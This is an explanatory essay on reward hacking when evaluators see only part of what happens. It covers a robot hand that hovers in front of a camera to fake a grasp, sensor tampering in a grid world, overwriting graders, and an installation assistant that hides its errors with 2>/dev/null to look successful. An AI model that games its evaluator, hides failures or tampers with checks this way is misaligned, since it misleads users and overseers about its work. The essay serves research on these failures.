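# How learning agents exploit what an evaluator cannot see

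## What an evaluator sees, and why a learner can exploit it

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system a high score in a way its designer would reject if they understood it. Much of it depends on what the evaluator cannot perceive. The evaluator is whoever or whatever does the scoring, such as a person watching a video, another model reading an answer, or a short program that runs tests. It can score only the information it receives, which usually leaves out some of what happened. A system that learns from such scores can pick up behaviour that looks right to the evaluator but is wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, defines reward hacking similarly, as a gain on a measured objective that comes from omissions or artifacts in the measurement and brings the intended outcome no closer.

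### The vocabulary of training

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner learns as it cleans a living room, and its owner checks the result from the doorway. The robot is the *agent*, the thing that acts. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action, such as turning left after bumping into a chair leg. A *reward* is a number the agent receives as a measure of how well it is doing. The owner gives it one point by pressing a button whenever the carpet looks clean.

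*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from such numbers. The basic idea, according to *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the subject, is that rewarding an agent for a behaviour makes the agent more likely to repeat it, much as a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting will sit more often.

The *state* is the complete description of the situation, including every crumb in the room, even those under the sofa. An *observation* is a partial description of the state, such as the carpet visible from the doorway. Textbooks mostly use "observation" for what the agent perceives, but for reward hacking the evaluator's observation matters most, and it can differ from the agent's.

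No owner will press a button after each of a million attempts. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) gets round this with a stand-in for the person. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps:

1. People judge samples of the agent's behaviour, often by picking the better of two.
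2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those judgements.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy until its behaviour scores well with the reward model.

A bakery could work the same way. The owner tastes a few hundred loaves, an apprentice learns her preferences, and from then on the bakers bake for the apprentice. If the owner never noticed that some loaves were raw in the middle, the apprentice won't mark them down either. Likewise, the mathematical objective in the third step has no term for what the person really wants. That step looks for the policy with the highest average r̂(x), where r̂(x) is the reward model's score for a sample of behaviour x, usually with an extra term that keeps the policy from drifting too far from where it began.

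The grader can also be a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT. An LLM that grades another model's output is called an *LLM judge*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common set-ups: the judge scores a single response, picks the better of two, or compares a response with a reference answer. Some developers use the verdicts only to measure a finished model, while others use them in training, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists under "model enhancement".

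An evaluator makes a *false positive* when it accepts a bad output as good, as a shop's banknote scanner does when it passes a forgery. A scanner that passes two out of every ten forgeries has a false positive rate of 20 per cent. In training, each false positive also rewards the policy for the behaviour that produced the bad output, which teaches the policy to repeat it. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training set-up in which an LLM judge was given the correct answer and assigned a reward of 1 to correct responses and 0 to all others. The paper warns that even with the correct answer available, a weaker judge may pass very long wrong answers and so mislead the model in training.

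### Same observation, same reward

Suppose the robot can get the carpet clear in either of two ways.

| | Vacuuming up the dust | Pushing the dust under the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| State afterwards | Dust in the bag | Dust under the sofa |
| Observation from the doorway | Clear carpet | Clear carpet |
| Reward | 1 | 1 |
| Work for the robot | Many passes over the whole room | One long push |

A state s produces an observation O(s). The reward depends on the state only through O(s), so if O(s₁) = O(s₂), the two states must earn the same reward, however much they differ. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a formal model that also covers what a person believes about the part of the state they can't see.

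When both behaviours earn the same reward, the robot will tend to learn the one it comes across more easily. Suppose that in its first hundred attempts it happens to clean thoroughly twice and to make a long push to the sofa twenty times. Each success earns a point, so training strengthens the push twenty times and the clean twice. The push then turns up more often in the next hundred attempts, and its lead grows. If the reward also subtracts points for time or battery use, the push wins outright, because it now earns more reward as well as occurring more often.

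Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this argument in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Developers combine everything they care about into a single score, so different behaviours, such as writing a valid proof and fabricating one, may get the same mark. When the score doesn't separate good work from its imitation, they write, training "will always favor the easier option". "Always" seems too strong, because the honest behaviour is sometimes easier to find, and then an evaluator that sees little can still train a good policy. The danger is in tasks where appearing to do the job is much easier than doing it.

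None of this requires the robot to intend to deceive, or to have a concept of an owner or a doorway. It only needs to have been rewarded for pushing in the past.

Training also changes the outputs the evaluator judges. According to Wang and colleagues, a high score and real quality tend to go together early in training. Strong optimisation then drives the policy towards unusual outputs, which the evaluator has rarely processed, and for these a high score no longer reliably indicates quality. A false positive rate measured on ordinary outputs before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards, when the policy has had thousands of chances to find outputs that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

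### Three limits on a view

The most direct limit on what an evaluator sees is the sensor. A flat image doesn't show depth, and Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that won approval from human raters by moving into their line of sight instead of to the object. They also point out that when samples leave out part of the state, a sample's quality can't be a function of what the rater sees. Hiring more raters to look at the same flat image doesn't help, because none of them can see the depth.

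Limited time and attention also restrict what an evaluator sees. A rater may have a complete record on the screen and read only a tenth of it. The rating then can't reflect the rest, so training proceeds as if the rest were missing. Casper and colleagues call this "effective partial observability" and note that raters often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to hurry.

Even an evaluator with a perfect view and unlimited time may check only what its criteria mention. A test script, for example, checks only the conditions its author wrote down. How much harm an omission does depends on what it leaves out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the example of a household robot that can clean an attic worth 1 to its owner, a bedroom worth 1.5 and a kitchen worth 3. The kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together, but a simplified measure that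 ignores this difference in value can send the robot to the attic and the bedroom. The paper's rule of thumb is that details can safely be left out if all of them together matter less than any single detail that stays in, though few people who write a marking scheme could say whether theirs meets this condition.

These limits call for different repairs. A second camera may supply the missing depth, but it doesn't help a rater who has only thirty seconds, and neither a camera nor more time adds a missing item to a checklist. Evaluators also fail for reasons unrelated to what they can see. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people who had the text and unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

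### Working outside the view, or changing it

An agent can exploit an evaluator's limited view by acting where the evaluator doesn't look. If the evaluator judges a room from the doorway, a cleaning agent can hide dust under the sofa without changing that view. A language model does the same when it makes up the reasoning that leads to its final answer and its evaluator checks only the answer.

An agent can also change what the evaluator sees. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this. An observation depends on the state and on the link between the state and the observation, which includes factors such as where the camera points, what stands in front of it, and whether the lens is clean. Some variation in this link is harmless, as when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers when it pushes the link outside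 the range its designer intended. When the evaluator relies on an instrument such as a camera, this is called *sensor tampering*.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a small grid world where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around. The reward function, the rule that turns observations into rewards, gives a reward for each diamond it registers in a goal area, but it registers only the four squares nearest the agent on one side. Each visit to a special square elsewhere on the grid adds a fake diamond to the picture, which they compare to taping a small photograph over part of the lens. The agent earns the most reward by visiting that square four times and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

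Both of these differ from rewriting the score itself. An agent that overwrites the grading program so that it always returns a pass doesn't need a blind spot, because the score no longer depends on what the evaluator sees. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of test data for reward-hacking detectors, puts this in a separate category, "reward tampering", because it needs a different fix. Locking the grading program stops an agent from overwriting it but doesn't remove the evaluator's blind spots, and a better camera doesn't help if the agent can edit the score afterwards.

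Wang and colleagues draw the line differently. They group camera-angle tricks with rewritten tests because in both, the agent interferes with the medium through which oversight works. Some cases are borderline, such as an agent that alters a test's timeout, which arguably changes both what the test can detect and its result.

### The cleaning robot of 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already described much of this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, including reward hacking, and illustrated them with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, they wrote, "it might disable its vision so that it won't find any messes". It might also cover the messes with something it can't see through, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about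 new ones. Each trick blocks information about messes that could have lowered the robot's reward.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists "partially observed goals" among the causes of reward hacking. It notes that most reinforcement learning assumes the agent experiences its reward directly, even when other parts of the world are hidden from it. This assumption suits a video game, where the score is on the screen. But a cleaning robot can confirm that an office is clean only through imperfect perception, so its designer ends up rewarding it for something like seeing few messes. The robot sees no messes when the office is clean, but also when it stops looking.

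In theory, a designer could avoid this problem. Amodei and colleagues note that some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. For example, such a function could keep track of a spill that the camera recorded and withhold reward if the camera went dark before any mopping. But they judge such a function prohibitively hard to use, because it would usually have to follow long and complicated chains of events. Everitt and colleagues run into a similar difficulty in their grid world. A reward function with access to the full history could reward only the correct moves (one step up, one to the right, stop), but a designer who can write that function might as well program the moves directly.

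The simpler remedies also have gaps. Capping the maximum reward blocks strategies that earn unusually large scores, but it doesn't stop a robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no mess, which earns only the ordinary score for a clean office. Using several different measures makes cheating harder, unless one trick fools them all. A more promising idea in the paper is to combine frequent quick checks with an occasional thorough one. A robot whose real reward comes from the thorough check has no reason to hide a mess under the rug, because its owner's pleased reaction would then stop predicting the reward. The method fails if the thorough check also misses the hidden mess.

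The cleaning robot is weak evidence, because Amodei and colleagues invented it as an example and ran no experiment with it. They described most work on the problem up to then as theoretical. They listed tampering with the score under a separate cause, "environmental embedding", and gave the example of a board-game agent that interferes with the sensor that counts its points.

Their example understates the problem in one respect. The robot's reward depends on what its own eyes see, so if it shuts them, it also can't find its way around the office or do anything else that needs sight. Everitt and colleagues observe that sharing observations in this way reduces the agent's incentive to tamper with them, and that this effect disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. A person who scores the agent from a video or a log relies on separate observations, which the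 agent can corrupt while still seeing its own work clearly.

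## The robot hand placed between the camera and the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (June 2017) announced a way of training agents from people's choices between short videos, developed with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It briefly describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the video.

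### From video clips to a reward

The robot learned by RLHF, in which a policy trains on a model of people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe this version of the method, which runs in a loop:

1. The policy moves the robot, at first at random, and the system takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from what the robot did.
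2. A person watches a pair and picks the clip that comes closer to the goal. She can also call a tie or answer "can't tell".
3. Her choices train the reward model r̂, which in turn trains the policy.
4. The changed policy produces new clips, and some of these go back to the person.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the clip's total score R is the sum of those numbers. The method assumes that a person will prefer clip A to clip B with probability

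P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the evaluator should pick A about 73 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts r̂, the reward estimate that produces the scores, so that these probabilities match the choices people made.

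If a rater compares real grasps with a hand that only hovers in front of a ball, and the two look the same on her screen, she'll pick each about fifty times in a hundred pairs. The formula gives 50 per cent only when R(A) = R(B), so the reward model learns to score the hover as highly as the grasp. Another thousand comparisons would only make the two scores more nearly equal.

The method allows for human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, so the predicted probability never goes above 95 per cent, however large the gap in scores. This accounts for a rater who sometimes presses the wrong key, but not for one who makes the same mistake whenever a hand lines up with a ball, because those mistakes all push the reward model in the same direction.

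The "can't tell" button doesn't help either, because a rater who sees what looks like a hand holding a ball has no reason to press it. The method discards comparisons that get this answer, which is sensible when the rater knows she is missing something. In one of the paper's tasks, for example, a robot balances a pendulum, and the instructions told raters to expect many "can't tells" because the pendulum can leave the screen, which anyone can notice.

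### Four seconds for each judgement

OpenAI published no figures for the grasping robot, but it did for its main demonstration, in which a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. The training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot gained about 70 hours of experience in a simulator running much faster than real time.

A person who makes 900 comparisons in under an hour has less than four seconds for each. Christiano and colleagues used 1.5-second clips for their simulated robots, so the person saw at most 45 minutes of video, roughly 1 per cent of what the robot did, and the reward model had to score the rest.

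OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and they thought the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one learned from human judgements. But because the method relies on so few judgements, a consistent error in them can do a lot of damage. If the grasping robot trained on a similar scale, one mistaken habit of judgement, repeated over a few hundred clips, could have set the reward for tens of hours of practice.

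### Two places that look like one

A flat image shows a point's direction but not its distance. In the simplest model, the pinhole camera, light from each point travels in a straight line through a tiny hole and lands on a flat surface behind it. If the surface is a distance f behind the hole, then a point at distance z in front of the hole and x to one side of the camera's axis lands f·x/z from the centre of the image.

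The numbers below are invented for illustration, with f set to 1. The last row adds a second camera, half a metre to the side of the first and pointing the same way.

| | Ball | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the camera | 1.0 m | 0.6 m |
| Distance from the axis | 0.10 m | 0.06 m |
| Position in the first camera's image | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Position in the second camera's image | −0.40 | −0.73 |

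In the first image, the hand and the ball appear at the same point, although they are about 0.40 m apart. The hand could be anywhere on the line between the camera and the ball and still appear there. In the second image, they appear well apart. The hand can line up with the ball in both images only if it is at the ball.

The hand's apparent size in the first image is a clue to its depth. A hand 0.6 m from the camera looks about 1.7 times as wide as the same hand 1.0 m away, and a careful rater who knew how big it should look might notice the difference. But she would have only a few seconds to notice it, and she may never have seen the simulated hand at the right distance.

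Retellings of the case often merge two different problems. The example above is about *depth ambiguity*, where the rater can see both the hand and the ball but can't tell how far apart they are. *Occlusion* means that one object hides another, which an agent exploits when it pushes a box in front of a camera. If the hand were transparent, the rater could see the whole ball but still wouldn't know how far behind the hand it was. And even a rater who knows exactly how far away the hand is may be unable to see whether the fingers touch the ball, because the back of the hand is in the way.

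Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) write in *Specification gaming* that the agent learned to fool the evaluator "by hovering between the camera and the object", which could mean either that the hand blocked the view or that the raters misjudged depth. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviours by AI systems, attribute the failure to people watching from a single perspective, which also fits both explanations. Depth ambiguity was probably the main problem, because OpenAI solved it by helping the raters judge depth, which wouldn't have helped them see an object hidden behind the hand.

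### Why training would find the hover first

OpenAI didn't explain how the robot came to hover, so the explanation here is an inference from the method.

At the start the arm flails, and none of the clips shows a grasp. The rater still has to choose, and she reasonably prefers the clip where the hand seems closer to the ball. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in the driving game Enduro, where raters tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. This helped the agent, which did better than one that learned from the game's own reward.

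The same lenient rating rewards the grasping robot for moving its hand closer to the ball *on the screen*. The robot can earn all of that reward by moving its hand into the camera's line of sight to the ball. After that, moving the hand along this line towards the ball changes little that the rater can judge, so the robot has no incentive to cross the remaining 40 centimetres.

The robot is also much more likely to find the hover by chance than a real grasp, just as the vacuum cleaner was more likely to find the push to the sofa. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the arm can stop at ten places along the line of sight and only one of them is at the ball. If it stops at each equally often, it hovers in front of the ball nine times for each time it reaches it. It then still has to open its fingers, close them around the ball and keep hold. If random movements achieve this once in a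 hundred tries, the robot hovers 900 times for every real grasp, and it learns nothing about contact or grip from hovering.

A robot that really grasps the ball can then lift it, and a rater would surely prefer a clip in which the ball goes up. But the robot has to produce such a clip before anyone can prefer it, and by then it may have settled into hovering. Very short clips make this worse because they can end before the lift begins.

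### Thick white lines

OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth, and reported that this "addressed this particular problem". They mentioned no change to the learning algorithm.

If adding the lines was enough, the learning algorithm had been working properly but from bad information. OpenAI didn't say how the lines helped. They may have given raters something to measure the hand against. For example, a hand that covers a line running well in front of the ball must be too close to the camera.

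The choices that raters had already made without the lines would also stay in the data, and the reward model would keep fitting them until someone deleted them or enough new choices outweighed them. OpenAI didn't say whether it started over.

In the announcement's animation, the robot fakes a grasp even though the white lines meant to prevent this are visible. OpenAI used the animation to illustrate both the trick and the lines, but didn't explain why they appear together. Perhaps the researchers replayed the old policy in the new scene, or recorded the animation early in retraining.

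*QT-Opt* (2018), a paper about robots that learn to grasp using camera images, uses a different fix. After each attempt, the robot moves its arm out of the camera's view and the system takes a picture of the bin. The robot then tries to drop whatever it is holding back into the bin, and the system takes a second picture. If the two pictures differ by more than a set threshold, the robot must have picked something up, and it earns a reward of 1. A hovering hand earns nothing, because the arm isn't in the picture and the contents of the bin haven't changed. Depth also doesn't matter much, because the test only checks whether something is missing from the bin.

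This check also makes mistakes. Its designers inspected 28 apparent failures by a policy that succeeded 96 per cent of the time and found that 3 were successful grasps. Missing a good grasp wastes some practice but doesn't teach the robot to cheat. Rewarding a failed grasp would be more worrying, and inspecting apparent failures can't reveal that error.

### One paragraph and an animation

OpenAI published little evidence for this famous example. It provided one short paragraph, an animation and a sentence on the repair. It didn't report how many times it trained the robot, how many of those runs ended in hovering, who the raters were or how often they were wrong. It also didn't report how often the robot actually grasped the object once the lines were in place. The example shows that this failure happened at least once, but not how common it is.

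The accompanying paper doesn't supply the missing details. It covers eight standard simulated robot tasks, seven Atari games and a few new behaviours such as the backflip, but not grasping. The version that Christiano and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, doesn't mention the case either. Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless cite the paper as the source of the animation. The case has been retold for nine years without any new evidence. Dharna and colleagues set out to check the stories in their collection and obtained new first-hand accounts for many of them, but for this one they list only OpenAI's announcement.

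To understand what went wrong, we would need to know what information the reward model received, and that detail is missing. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues gave it the same small images of the screen that the policy received. For the simulated robots, they used a small network that took numerical features of the simulation as input. If the grasping robot's reward model also used numerical features, it may well have had the positions of the hand and the ball, and so could have distinguished hovering from grasping. In that case, it gave them the same score because the raters had, and extra sensors would not have helped without better labels. If the reward model instead used the raters' camera images, it lacked depth information, as the raters did.

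The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because raters can't see torques directly, so a reward that included them would match the raters' preferences poorly. This made the benchmark fairer, but the same fix wouldn't work for grasping, because the task is to grip the object and raters can't see whether the hand has done so.

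DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a companion announcement, also leaves out the grasping robot and describes a different failure. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, an agent playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth endlessly instead of trying to win the point. The reward model had overestimated the value of situations that nobody had judged. New comparisons can correct that error, because a person watching an endless rally can see that nobody is scoring. For the grasping robot, new comparisons from the same camera would have repeated the original mistake.

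### Did the robot trick anyone?

OpenAI wrote that its method can lead agents to adopt "policies that trick the evaluators". Dharna and colleagues go further, introducing the case as one where training can lead a model "to deceptively shape what that person sees". Put more plainly, people labelled some clips wrongly and the agent learned from those labels.

The plainer description is closer to how the method works. The policy began with random movements, and its only information about the raters' judgements was the reward. Like the vacuum cleaner, it could learn its behaviour, here placing the hand between the camera and the object, without any notion of an observer.

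Moving the raters' camera to one side after training could distinguish between the two readings. A policy that had only learned which positions earn reward would keep the hand between the object and the camera's old position, in plain view of the moved camera. If the policy had learned to exploit whatever the raters currently see, it would move the hand between the object and the camera's new position. OpenAI reported no such test, but a policy trained from scratch on one camera angle would very probably keep the hand where it was.

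The word "mislabelling" understates the problem, because each false positive in training makes the hand hover more often, which gives the evaluator more chances to be wrong. Similarly, birds that overlook moths resembling bark make such moths more common in later generations, though the moths don't plan anything. "Trick" is a fair word for this process as long as it doesn't imply intent, and the formal definition of deceptive inflation by Lang and colleagues doesn't require intent.

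Before the white lines were added, the picture didn't show the raters whether the robot had picked up the object. They presumably knew what picking something up means, and with the lines in place they apparently judged it well enough. This doesn't quite fit OpenAI's explanation, which was that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct, and that someone who understands the task poorly will give less helpful feedback.

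## The assistant that hides its error messages

If a rater watching a video can't see whether a robot hand is holding a ball, she has to guess, and the robot's reward depends on her guess. Lang and colleagues modeled such guesses mathematically. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software, and the rater sees a log file instead of a video.

### One log, two explanations

A user wants the drivers for her Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running heavy calculations on the card. The assistant installs the drivers first, because CUDA doesn't work without them. After that it has three options:

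- stop there;
- install CUDA normally, so that the log records either a success or an error;
- install CUDA with `2>/dev/null` added to the command, which throws away any error messages but still lets a success message through.

The user doesn't watch any of this. She compares logs two at a time and picks the better one, and RLHF trains the assistant on her choices. A log that mentions only the drivers is the same whether the assistant stopped after installing them or went on to try CUDA, failed and threw away the error.

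### True return and apparent return

The *return* of a run s, G(s), is the total reward for everything that actually happened in it. In the example, working drivers add 1 and a working CUDA installation adds another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding a failure subtracts a further r because the user objects to the hiding. The numbers below use r = 1.

The user can't work out G(s) because she sees only the log, O(s). Instead, she has a belief B(s | o), the probability she gives to run s after seeing log o. For the log that mentions only the drivers, her belief is described by a single number, p_hide, the probability that the assistant hid a failure. Suppose p_hide = 0.5.

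She values a log by averaging over the runs that could have produced it, which gives every run an *apparent return*:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′.

For the drivers-only log, this comes to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| After the drivers, the assistant... | The log shows | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | drivers | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA successfully | drivers, CUDA | 11 | 11 |
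| fails and logs the error | drivers, error | −4 | −4 |
| fails and hides the error | drivers | −5 | −2 |

In the model, the user chooses between two logs by the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used, with apparent returns as the scores. Standard RLHF wrongly assumes that she saw the whole of both runs. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns G_obs and treats it as G. (It may be off by a constant, but adding the same number to every run doesn't change which policy is best.)

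Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An assistant that logs its errors earns 3.5 on average and also appears to earn 3.5, because the evaluator can see from the logs what happened. An assistant that hides its errors earns 3 on average but appears to earn 4.5. RLHF favours the higher apparent average, so it trains the assistant to hide its errors.

### How suspicious the user has to be

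A more suspicious user would value the drivers-only log less. In general its apparent return is

(1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_hide × (5 + r).

An error in the log has an apparent return of −4. Hiding it pays as long as the drivers-only log looks better than that, which means as long as

p_hide < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so the user has to be more than 83 per cent sure that a missing CUDA message means a hidden failure before hiding the error stops benefiting the assistant. The threshold falls if she minds hidden failures more, to 50 per cent with r = 5 and 10 per cent with r = 45. The chance that CUDA installs successfully doesn't matter, because the two policies differ only when the installation fails.

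The right level of suspicion changes during training. Suppose a new assistant picks each of its three options equally often. Half of its hidden attempts fail, so of every three drivers-only logs, two come from stopping and one from a hidden failure. The right level of suspicion is then 33 per cent, which is far too low to deter hiding. Training makes hiding more common, and once the assistant always hides, every drivers-only log conceals a failure. A user who keeps her estimate of 33 per cent, which was correct at the start, is now badly wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that a user who always knew the current policy and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing any logs, but they call this assumption unrealistic.

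If CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But a hidden attempt to install CUDA always looks better to the user than stopping, however suspicious she is. Stopping always leaves a log that shows only the drivers, while a hidden attempt leaves either that same log or a visible success.

The user's suspicion can even cause a new problem. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the user is 90 per cent sure that a drivers-only log hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is truly worth 1 but appears to be worth −4.4. A normal attempt at CUDA, which shows any error, is worth −2.5 both in truth and in appearance. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that fails nine times out of ten.

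The user cannot always fix this by answering differently. Lang and colleagues describe a choice between three actions, a, b and c, in which c is the best but no pattern of answers leads the agent to choose it. The result of c usually looks identical to that of b, but c occasionally produces the result of a by accident. If the user favours the result that b and c appear to share, the agent chooses b, which produces it every time. If she favours the result of a, the agent chooses a.

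### Paying to be believed

In a second example, successes are missing from the log instead of errors. The assistant has installed Python, a programming language, and can now add NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. The installer normally reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The assistant can turn on verbose logging, which shows that NumPy was installed but fills the log with text the user would rather not see.

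A working NumPy adds 5 to the user's payoff, a failure subtracts 1, and the long log subtracts r. Here r = 1, the installation has a 50 per cent chance of success, and payoffs are counted from the point where Python is in place. The sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a silent log means NumPy installed successfully, and the optimist thinks the chance is 90 per cent.

| | True value | Apparent value to the sceptic | Apparent value to the optimist |
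|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Quiet installation is the best policy, but neither user's feedback leads to it. The sceptic trains the assistant to produce logs she doesn't want, while the optimist trains it to do nothing because she assumes NumPy is already installed. Feedback starts to favour doing nothing once the user's belief that NumPy is installed passes 30 per cent, where 5 × 0.3 equals the 1.5 that verbose logging earns.

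Quiet installation is not better than stopping at any belief in between, because at best it leaves the same silent log and at worst it leaves an error.

### Deception without intent

Lang and colleagues define these failures using two kinds of error. A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. Its *underestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent return falls short of its true return, or zero if it doesn't. A policy's E⁺ is the average overestimation error over the runs it produces, and its E⁻ is the average underestimation error.

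A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if its E⁺ and its average apparent return are both higher. The assistant that hides CUDA errors fits this definition. Its hidden failures look 3 points better than they are (−2 instead of −5) and make up half of its runs, so its E⁺ is 1.5. For the assistant that logs its errors, E⁺ is 0.

A policy shows *overjustification* if its E⁻ and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's. The user is less likely to undervalue its work, but the work is worse. Verbose logging for the sceptic is an example. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends his weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

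Neither definition depends on what the agent wants or knows. Lang and colleagues adapt a philosophical account of deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for some purpose other than the truth, and they take that purpose to be a higher score in training. Some other researchers also require intention. Leaving it out means nobody has to settle whether an installation assistant can intend anything. But E⁺ depends on the user's belief and the true return, and people rarely know either outside a worked example.

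The definitions also cover some odd cases. An assistant that stops after Python to please the optimist counts as overjustifying as well as inflating, even though it hasn't justified anything, because it removes the small underestimation that quiet installation would have caused. In another of the paper's examples, some runs start in a bad state through no fault of the agent, and the agent learns to give up real reward to take a route that leaves the user unsure where it started. An overestimate isn't always a sign of failure, since the truly best action can also look better than it is.

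### Why at least one of them must occur

The paper's central theorem compares a truly best policy with a policy that looks best to the user. It assumes that neither policy is both truly best and best-looking, and that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always produces the same observation. Under these conditions, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one.

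The proof rests on simple bookkeeping. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any run, so the overestimation minus the underestimation is just the apparent return minus the true return. Averaged over a policy's runs, with J for the average true return and J_obs for the average apparent return, this becomes

E⁺ − E⁻ = J_obs − J.

When the best-looking policy replaces the truly best one, J_obs rises and J falls, so J_obs − J grows. E⁺ − E⁻ equals that difference and must grow by the same amount, which requires E⁺ to rise or E⁻ to fall. If E⁺ rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and if E⁻ falls, it meets the definition of overjustification. In the CUDA example, J_obs rises by 1 and J falls by 0.5, so the difference grows by 1.5, which matches the increase in E⁺.

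The earlier step showing that standard RLHF learns G_obs relies on deterministic observations, and the derivation fails if observations are random. The result also describes an ideal learner with unlimited comparisons, so it shows what training rewards but doesn't predict how far a particular training run will go. It also applies to direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model.

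Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality in which the evaluator's net error in the policy's favour must grow by at least as much as the true return falls. A policy that does much worse than the best one can therefore win only by misleading the evaluator a great deal. But a policy that misleads the evaluator a great deal may do only slightly worse than the best one.

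### Telling the learner what the user couldn't see

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it assumes the user's choice reflects what happened, when she is judging what she thinks happened. If the learner knew her beliefs, it could look for rewards that would explain her choices given those beliefs.

This works for NumPy. Suppose the optimist's choices imply that a silent log is worth 4.5 more than stopping really is. The learner can calculate the value of stopping from other comparisons, because logged failures before and after the Python installation show the value of each step. It can also use her 90 per cent estimate of the chance of a quiet success. The quiet success must therefore be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more than stopping, which is correct.

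A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to discard errors. Both outcomes have a true value of 10. If the user, on seeing a success, thinks the two are equally likely, her choices reveal only their average value. A learner that assigned 30 to success with errors suppressed and −10 to success with normal logging would therefore predict all her choices perfectly. It would also train the assistant to suppress errors.

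Lang and colleagues give the general condition for this. A change to the return function goes undetected if it averages to zero under the user's belief for every possible observation (it is in ker **B**) and some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce it (it is in im **Γ**). They call the set of all such changes, ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, the *ambiguity*. The user's choices determine G, up to a constant, exactly when this set contains only zero. Otherwise more comparisons don't help, because the competing return functions predict identical answers.

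They tested the corrected method on four versions of their examples, with r = 1 and a simulated user:

| Task and success rate | User's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF learned to | Corrected method learned to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | hide errors | hide errors | log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | log errors | stop | stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | stop | install quietly | install quietly |
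| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | log verbosely | install quietly | install quietly |

The corrected method found the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF found it in none. But the ambiguity remains in the second CUDA case, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck, so only the two NumPy results show what the theory predicts.

These simulations test the algebra, with no language model or human rater involved. The learner received the simulated user's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of different runs. In a wider set of simulations of standard RLHF, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted in every CUDA setting and in all but four NumPy settings.

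The correction also needs an accurate account of the user's beliefs, which differ from person to person. Small mistakes in that account do only limited harm when there is no ambiguity, but otherwise the learner may choose a return function whose best policy is even worse than the one standard RLHF would have found.

### Beliefs about features

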